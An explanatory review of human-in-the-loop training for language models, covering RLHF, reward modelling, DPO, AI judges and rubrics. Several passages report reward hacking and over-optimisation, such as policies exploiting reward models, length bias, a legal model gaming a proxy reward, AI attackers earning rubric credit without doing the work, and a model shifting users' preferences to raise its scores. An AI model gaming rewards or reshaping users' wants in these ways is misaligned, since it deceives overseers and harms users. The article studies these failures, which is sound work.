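# Human-in-the-loop and interactive learning for aligning general-purpose AI models with broadly shared values

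## What it means to keep human judgement in the training loop

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that people can use for many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents, writing software or giving advice. The best-known examples are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model much of its knowledge but does little to make it respond usefully to a person.

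Human-in-the-loop training uses people's judgements of a model's behaviour to change that behaviour, and collects more judgements as it changes. Developers rely on it because much of what they want from a model is easier to recognise than to specify. For example, most people can read two pieces of advice and say which they would rather have received, even though nobody has a formula for good advice.

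### From predicting text to answering people

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows what pretraining leaves undone by comparing how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with what looks like stray text from web pages, including a deadline under an internet gambling law and a note about the Gregorian calendar. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

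That further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble good responses to sample prompts and train the model to imitate them token by token. Imitation teaches the model the format of question and answer, but not which of two plausible answers is worse.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It turns the heater on and off at random at first, but after many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The rule that links each situation to an action is called the policy. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the model itself, seen as a set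 of probabilities over the responses it might give. The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer reading, but no instrument measures the quality of advice, so people have to judge it.

### One request for advice

Lambert offers two possible replies a model could give to someone who says they are panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person that they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests practising once, choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and then getting some rest.

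If the model produces both replies and a human judge prefers the warmer one, the two replies and the judge's choice form a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many pairs, from many judges and on many prompts, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good people would find a response. The original model, called the policy, then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The next person who writes in a panic will probably get something closer to the warm reply, even though no judge saw that person's message.

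The judge's choice in this example could have taught the model different things. The warm reply is kinder, but it is also longer and its advice is more specific. The preference pair records only which reply won, so it fits a judge who likes detail as well as it fits one who values kindness. Lambert notes that RLHF can produce a bias towards length, as one would expect if training picks up whatever happens to accompany a winning answer.

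RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Developers also use RL on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems. Advice to a nervous speaker has no single correct answer to check against, so human judgement still matters there.

### Where people enter, and how often

People can give feedback in several ways besides choosing between two replies. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models, and found ratings on scales, comments in ordinary language, edits and example answers written by people. For the presentation request, a person could write the ideal reply from scratch, strike out only "stop overthinking it", or explain in a sentence why the blunt reply grates.

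People also set priorities. Someone has to decide whether judges should reward reassurance when the speaker's slides are poor, and that decision goes into the judges' guidelines or into a constitution, a short list of written principles that an AI model applies in place of human judges. This is probably the most powerful way for people to influence training, since one line of guidance can change the outcome of thousands of comparisons, and it is often the least visible. Kirk and colleagues counted at least 13 papers in which the researchers themselves did this general kind of work, such as drafting a constitution, picking the topics or writing the seed examples.

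Users' reactions are also a kind of feedback, whether or not they intend them as such. Some systems in the same survey inferred approval from users' language or emotion.

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead group human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment phases, which can repeat. An evaluator may send a system back for more training or decide that the developers posed the wrong problem. After deployment, the developers must decide whether to let the system keep learning, keep its policy fixed or retrain it. Retzlaff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop method, even when the finished system works alone, because people define the task.

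Defining a training task involves human judgement, but if that is enough, every trained system has a human in its loop. A narrower test, whether human judgement is ongoing, is more useful here. Judgement is ongoing when people judge what the current model does and their judgements change the model they judge next. A set of comparisons that a company buys once and reuses for a year is human feedback, but it fails this test. Practice ranges from offline training, which uses judgements gathered once beforehand, through periodic training, which gathers them in a few rounds, to online training, which gathers them continuously as the model changes.

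### From key presses to language models

Early work assumed continuous human judgement. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed a framework in which a person trains a software agent by signalling approval and disapproval. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), nine people trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Each agent modelled its trainer's signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, so at least in Tetris, human judgement made learning faster but did not produce the best final performance.

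Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same move earns less praise later. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could adapt to changing standards in case they were right.

Giving feedback by pressing a key for every move would not scale to tasks that take thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare pairs of one- or two-second video clips. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned from the rewards that a reward model predicted, the system selected pairs of clips of that behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model was continually refitted to all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. It is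 not obvious how to write a reward function for a backflip, but a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

The same paper has the clearest early evidence that the timing of judgement matters. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing extremely long rallies. The early comparisons covered a beginner's play, so as the policy improved, it reached situations they did not include and went on maximising a reward that captured only part of the game. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback needs to be "intertwined with RL learning".

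The comparisons in that test came from a program with access to the true reward, so stale data was enough to cause the failure even without careless or inconsistent judges. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because they start from pretraining rather than random play, and their behaviour may change less during training.

According to Lambert, researchers began extending RLHF to language models in 2019. They used it to train models to summarise text and then to follow instructions, notably in OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. ChatGPT's release later made RLHF widely known.

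Another reason to keep asking people for judgements is that their preferences may change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a snapshot of what they want can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Fresh judgements would only partly solve this, because if a model has itself shifted what its users want, their new judgements will approve of the shift. The model could then keep raising its scores by changing people, and the feedback alone would not reveal it.

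### Preferences, values and alignment targets

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a particular situation, and values underlie such rankings. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Their example is choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open, but that is only a practical condition. Wanting a place that allows for intimacy counts as a value because the chooser cares about intimacy for its own sake.

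On this definition, two people can share a preference for different reasons, and the same value can lead to opposite preferences when the options change. This matters for training because comparisons directly record people's preferences, and their values have to be inferred from those.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Revealed preferences are practical to use because developers can observe them in people's behaviour, but Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on them alone. People sometimes choose what harms them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Finally, people who have been deprived may have learned to want little, so a system that satisfies their preferences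 would help keep them deprived.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the objection further and rejects the assumption that alignment should be based on preferences, whether one person's or the aggregate of many people's. But values are harder to define. Gabriel describes them roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, which Klingefjord and colleagues consider too vague to put into practice. Kirk and colleagues also found that papers use "preferences" inconsistently, to mean anything from stylistic taste to principles of behaviour.

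An alignment target is the stated values or behaviour that developers try to train into a model. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more strictly, as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. A collection of preference pairs and a constitution that an AI judge applies both qualify. A company's promise that its model will be kind does not qualify until someone works out how to score kindness.

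### Three readings of "broadly shared"

A common proposal is that the target should contain the values people broadly share. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) concedes that universally consistent human values may not exist, but holds that some values appear across different cultures. However, "broadly shared" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

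A value can be called broadly shared when most people endorse it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took roughly this approach in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widespread moral judgements. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded those with low agreement. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and drew their writers from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. These choices are sensible for a test that needs clear answers, but they mean that the agreement in the collection is partly a product of the filtering. Learning to do well on ETHICS therefore gives a model little guidance on requests that would divide these people.

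People may also agree on what a value means but weigh it differently. Two judges might understand honesty and kindness in the same way and still disagree about whether to tell the panicking speaker that the slides are weak, so no single reply will satisfy both. Agreement on what a value means is also harder to establish than it looks. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about how to interpret them. Some people apply fairness only to procedures, for example, while others also apply it to outcomes. Kirk and colleagues make the same complaint about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which they call "empty signifiers", words that everyone views favourably and fills with their own meaning. One way to check whether people agree on what honesty means would be to ask them whether a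 reply is honest, separately from asking whether they prefer it.

The last possibility is that people accept the procedure that chose the value, including those who would have chosen another. Gabriel favours something close to this. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, since encoding one moral doctrine, even a true one, would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Klingefjord and colleagues tested a procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked participants what mattered to them in three contentious requests for advice, including one about abortion. The participants then judged which values were wiser in each context. Afterwards, 89% thought the result was fair, even if the group had not voted their own value the wisest.

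That figure is striking for such topics, but it measures acceptance of a process among people from one country who had just taken part in it. The study also did not train a model on the result. It is still unclear whether people who never took part would accept the outcome, or would still accept it after seeing how a model behaved.

Training a model on human judgement raises the questions of whether the loop captures what people value or only what they happened to pick from the options in front of them, and whether what it captures generalises. Judges can see only a small fraction of what a general-purpose model might do, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained well to answer Holocaust denial will not necessarily respond well to someone who denies that vaccines work.

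## How judgements become a reward signal

What a reward model can learn from human judgement depends partly on what developers ask people to do.

### What to ask people for

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. When a person compares two responses, the options are those two responses. When a person writes an ideal response as a demonstration, the options are all the responses they could have written. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a small grid, a comparison cuts the set of possible reward functions in half, and a demonstration leaves fewer still. But a demonstration doesn't show which alternatives the person considered. Someone who writes a brisk reply to a panicking speaker may have rejected a warmer one or never thought of it, and the learning system has to assume one or the other.

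For language models, the main choices are these:

| What the person does | What the developer learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an ideal response | What a good answer looks like, even if the model would never have produced it | Slow, and the person must be able to do the task |
| Chooses between two responses | Which one is better | Gives no reason and no size of gap |
| Rates one response on a scale | Roughly how good it is | Hard to do consistently for complex requests |
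| Edits a response | Exactly what to change | Takes a lot of effort, and editors may follow their own taste |
| Writes criticism | What is wrong and why | Needs converting into training data |

Two ratings imply a choice and also give the size of the gap, but the implied choice can differ from the one people make directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and choices for the same responses and found that they conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Some of these conflicts may be a tie under one method and a winner under the other, because a pair counted as consistent only if both methods gave the same result. People also seem to have applied different standards in the two tasks, sometimes rating the denser response higher but choosing the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

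Much of the effort in comparing responses goes into reading them, so asking people for more detail can add little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to mark passages they liked or disliked in two long responses, tick reasons, and then choose between the two. This took 455 seconds on average, against 419 for the choice alone. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it, so one session yielded about ten pairs instead of one. Human judges clearly preferred the model trained on these rewrites to one trained on plain choices. Most of the gain remained when the researchers paired only the original response with its final rewrite, so the clearer contrast within each pair probably mattered more than the number of pairs.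 They tested only one small model, with 8 billion parameters.

Criticism in ordinary language needs a similar conversion. In the recipe from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model writes several revisions in response to a person's criticism, a scoring function picks the one that best addresses it, and developers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written criticism from more than 7,000 people on 81,642 responses, and asked other workers to edit 14,461 responses to address the criticism. Early on, many editors ignored the criticism and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits tended to shorten the response, probably because deleting is easier than writing.

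People also leave things out when they write criticism. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compared several sources of feedback for revising websites. Written comments produced the fewest criticisms and generally the smallest revisions, while criticisms inferred from how people used the sites led to much more new code. More code does not necessarily make a better site, but the difference suggests that people do not write down every problem they have with it.

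No type of feedback works best for every task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types in ten simulated control tasks. Descriptions, which attach a score to a general type of situation, usually worked best, though demonstrations did in a swimming task. A program generated all the feedback, so the experiment did not measure how much effort each type requires from people. Comparisons became common largely because developers assume that people find them easier to give than absolute scores.

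### From choices to scores

A reward model has to give each response a number, but a comparison supplies only a winner. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Lambert sets out, assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, s, and that choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that a judge picks response A over response B is A's share of the total:

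P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is three times as strong as B, judges should pick it 75% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write the strength as the exponential of a score r, which is always positive: s = exp(r). Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

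The last expression is the sigmoid of r(A) − r(B), written σ(r(A) − r(B)). The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

To train the reward model, developers show it the prompt and both responses, and penalise it according to how unlikely it made the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

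Minimising the average of this loss over all the pairs finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the reward model gives the warm reply (A) to the panicking speaker a score of 1.2 and the blunt reply (B) a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge picks A. If the judge picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The adjustment to the difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, so it is 2.7 times as large when the judge picks B as when the judge picks A.

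The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same results as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so both responses might be poor even if their scores are high.

The size of a gap is easy to misread because it reflects only how often judges choose one reply over the other. If 73 of 100 judges choose the warm reply, training pulls the gap towards 1. A weak preference and a disagreement over values can therefore produce the same gap: every judge may slightly prefer warmth and choose a little erratically, or 27 of them may firmly believe that nervous people need blunt advice.

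### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an influential early use of this method on a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Training had three stages:

1. Labellers wrote ideal responses, and the team used a set of about 13,000 prompts with such responses for supervised fine-tuning.
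2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs with the loss above.
3. The team ran reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores on about 31,000 further prompts. No person labelled anything at this stage.

In the third stage, the team also subtracted from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. Without a restraint like this, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

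Labellers preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, though, and the reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of their choices (and slightly fewer for labellers it had not learned from). The highest accuracy a reward model could have reached depends on how the disagreement was distributed, so the near match does not show that this one had learned everything it could. If labellers were evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, no reward model could have beaten about 73%. But labellers would also agree 73% of the time if every pair split them 84 to 16, and then a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. To save money,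 Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most of the comparisons, so for most pairs the data do not show whether labellers would have disagreed.

Collecting several labels for each pair helps, but developers then have to decide how to handle disagreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair. They kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining 40,476 pairs had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this agreement to careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. Some of the discarded judgements were surely mistakes, but the filter also removed pairs for being "overly subjective", and differences in values would be most likely to show on those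 pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of their labellers, rather than to human values in any broader sense. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written.

### Why a choice does not reveal its reason

Even if judges agreed perfectly, a reward model could predict their choices for the wrong reasons. This is usually hard to detect because an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model makes it possible to check, because it is a language model that writes a critique of both responses before giving a verdict.

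*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human-written ones. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The AI judge correctly preferred the first, but it called both factually accurate and praised the first for its structure, whereas the human critic had objected to historical errors in the second. Across mainstream models, typically 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and the share reached 44% in one small model. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics problems, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer, whereas a judge with only two possible verdicts can be right half the time by guessing.

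An AI model compared the critiques in this experiment, and it may have marked down some that were sound but differed from the human one. Still, the training results suggest that reasons carry useful information. Wang and colleagues gave the AI judge a bonus when its verdict was right and its main arguments matched the human critic's. This judge's verdicts became more accurate than those of one rewarded for verdicts alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the team also trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs that had no human critique.

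Annotators' explanations for their choices may also leave out some of what influenced them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify its annotators' explanations. Factors close to helpfulness appeared in 90.1% of them, stylistic factors in 5.9%, and factors linked to sycophancy, such as similarity to the views in the prompt, in 1.4%. The paper takes this as evidence that its guidance to focus on substance worked. That may be right, but earlier studies had found that style and sycophancy do influence choices, and people who have just read instructions to ignore style are unlikely to write that it persuaded them.

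### Reflection before the reward

It may help to have people first work out the reasons for their answers, if they haven't already, before anyone builds a reward from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people do this through conversation. In their first study, each participant taught the system what "respectful" behaviour meant to them. Participants watched a software agent in a small farming game, where it could pick apples and collect rubbish in its own or others' orchards.

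The system first showed the participant a few deliberately varied examples of behaviour and asked whether each was respectful and why. A language model then listed features the participant seemed to be relying on and suggested others to consider. The participant responded to these suggestions and could revise their earlier answers. Next, the system asked about the example whose classification was most uncertain. Finally, the whole conversation was used to instruct a language model to label new behaviour as respectful or not, and these labels served as the reward.

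Among 21 participants, this personal judge matched their later labels with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A version that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%.

The comparison with ordinary training is less clear-cut. In the farming game, a small neural network trained on 30 of one person's labels reached 59%, and one trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing, because participants meant such different things by respect. In the driving dilemmas, similar networks reached 79% with one person's labels and 77% with everyone's, both well above the dialogue system. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, but in the farming study it took participants about 16 minutes,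 while labelling 50 scenarios afterwards took them under 14.

It is also unclear how much the dialogue uncovered people's values and how much it changed them. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the system suggested new features, and all participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. Some of the measured accuracy could therefore come from participants adopting the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues would probably reply that people construct their preferences by reflecting, so some change is intended. Researchers could separate the two effects by checking whether people still endorse their new definition weeks later, or whether they reach a similar one after talking to a system that makes different suggestions. Neither study did this, and neither tested the method on a language model's responses.

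### AI judges, principles and rubrics

AI judges attract developers because they are cheap. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues spent $600 on about 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. GPT-3.5 matched the majority choice of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. An AI judge could stand in for one more human annotator fairly well, although this is a weak standard when people agree so little.

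AI judges have since become central to post-training, and much of people's work is now writing down what the judges should look for. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process in detail for an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. The company began with a ranked list of principles. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and user instructions cannot override them. Accuracy and following instructions come next, and helpfulness covers the default style of interaction. The developers then turned these principles into rules for giving rewards.

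For factual questions, an AI judge compares the model's answer with a reference and awards 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. A reward of 0.8 for declining would have produced a much more cautious model. The choice of 0.5 is a value judgement about how much worse it is to answer wrongly than to decline, and it affects every factual answer even though no person judges the answers.

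For tasks with many requirements, people or AI models write a rubric, a list of separate criteria for the judge to check. One set of writing and planning tasks had about 22 criteria per prompt, and a response earned a reward only if it met all of them. Rubrics can have loopholes, so for professional tasks such as preparing financial documents, Reflection gave AI attackers the rubric and had them try to earn credit without doing the work. One judge marked the result against the rubric, while another considered only whether it achieved the underlying goal. If the judges disagreed, the rubric probably needed fixing.

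Open-ended conversation is harder to reduce to a checklist. A generative reward model compared each conversational response with a fixed reference on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts.

To calibrate its judges against people, Reflection collected human judgements every two weeks of responses from its latest models on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people labelling each pair. The developers then searched for the wording of the judge's instructions that best reproduced those judgements. The resulting judge agreed with the human labels better than people agreed with each other. It predicted that the finished model would have a 56.5% win rate against GLM-5.2, a competing model, and the win rate from human raters was 56.3%.

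This is impressive, but a win rate is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge can get the win rate right and still misjudge many individual responses, or judge them correctly for bad reasons. Reflection also averaged only the three closest of the five labels on each pair, so its judges learned to match a consensus that excluded the most unusual opinions.

The company's own training runs show why people still have to check. In the first version of the conversational training, scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The reward model also gave higher scores to long responses, so the developers subtracted a penalty for length. Tasks that required the model to ask users for missing information led it to ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. The developers added graders to penalise this, and weighted each penalty by how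 precisely it matched human labels.

Human labels thus supply few of the individual rewards in this kind of training, and are used mainly to calibrate and test the judges that assign the rewards. People still write the principles and many of the rubrics, and provide specialist knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for coding questions. It noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models. Human judges can be misled, and an AI judge calibrated to them can reproduce their mistakes.

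Calibration can also go out of date. When Reflection's people judged early versions of the model, coverage mattered most, meaning whether a response dealt with every part of the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A judge calibrated only on the early responses could have kept rewarding thoroughness after people had begun to want more concise responses.

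## Repeating the loop and choosing what to ask

A reward model is most reliable on responses similar to those people judged, but training shifts the policy's responses away from these. Developers can limit this shift, collect new judgements as training continues, or do both. How many judgements they need depends partly on which responses they ask people to judge.

### The objective

In its standard form, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

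E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the current policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses, so the first term is the policy's average score.

The second term is the KL penalty. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give a response, that response contributes log 4, or about 1.39. The weight β sets how many points of reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of divergence.

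The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the score:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives the panicking speaker the warm reply half the time and the blunt one half the time, and the scores are again 1.2 and 0.2. With β = 1, the best policy gives the warm reply 73% of the time, the same as the share of judges who would choose it. This rises to 88% with β = 0.5 and to over 99.99% with β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy give the majority's preferred reply almost every time.

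In practice, developers use small values of β. Li and Yan (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the best β for InstructGPT was around 0.01 to 0.02. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Training runs normally stop well short of the theoretical optimum, so the choice of when to stop also restrains the policy.

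### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) set out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, starts by solving the equation above for the score. This gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), so every policy implies a reward function. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels, leaving:

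loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. DPO takes less compute than RLHF because developers do not have to train a second model or generate responses during training. But ordinary DPO trains only on the responses already in its dataset, however much the policy has changed since people judged them.

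### When the score rises and quality falls

If developers optimise a policy hard enough for a high score, its real quality can stop improving and then decline while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking true quality throughout training would have required too many human judgements, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. Then they optimised against each proxy using RL or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest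 proxy score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

Roughly, a measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

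A reward model's bias towards length shows how the decline can happen. If longer responses were usually better among the ones people judged, the policy improves at first by writing more. Eventually its responses become longer than any that people judged, and extra length no longer improves them, but the reward model's score keeps rising.

In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't improve the direction it moves in, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

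Bai and colleagues found signs of the same problem when the labels came from people instead of a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. This test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes.

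Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied it in these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it can begin before DPO has gone through its training data once.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because it measures only how much the probabilities have changed, and a small change to the wrong probabilities can do a lot of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning against a proxy reward. Over three early checkpoints, the model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose, yet the recorded divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and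 contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

The decline is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overstates every response's quality by the same amount. It still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages.

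If so, more judgements should allow more optimisation before quality falls, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much more. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is the smaller quantity, developers are being too cautious for the data they have. When log M is smaller, extra divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. K should therefore grow in step with log M.

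This implies steeply diminishing returns. In the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted curve over that range using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted well. But a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs without information about which responses are better. A developer who uses earlier answers to choose the next question might do better.

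### Fresh judgements on the current model

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether training is offline or online from whose responses the model learns from. Training is on-policy if the model learns from its own current responses, and off-policy if the responses came from elsewhere. An RLHF run with a frozen reward model is on-policy, because the model being trained keeps generating new responses. But if developers collected all the human judgements beforehand, those judgements are offline, and nobody checks the reward model's scores on the new responses.

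Anthropic was an early user of repeated human feedback for a general-purpose assistant. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-quality responses in the data. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this about once a week. They called it online training, but it is periodic training in the terms used here, because they trained new models in each round.

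Since RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, they deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse. The comparisons also became harder to predict, probably because the responses were all fairly good. The final reward model matched 74% of choices on the original data but only 67% on the data from the updated policies.

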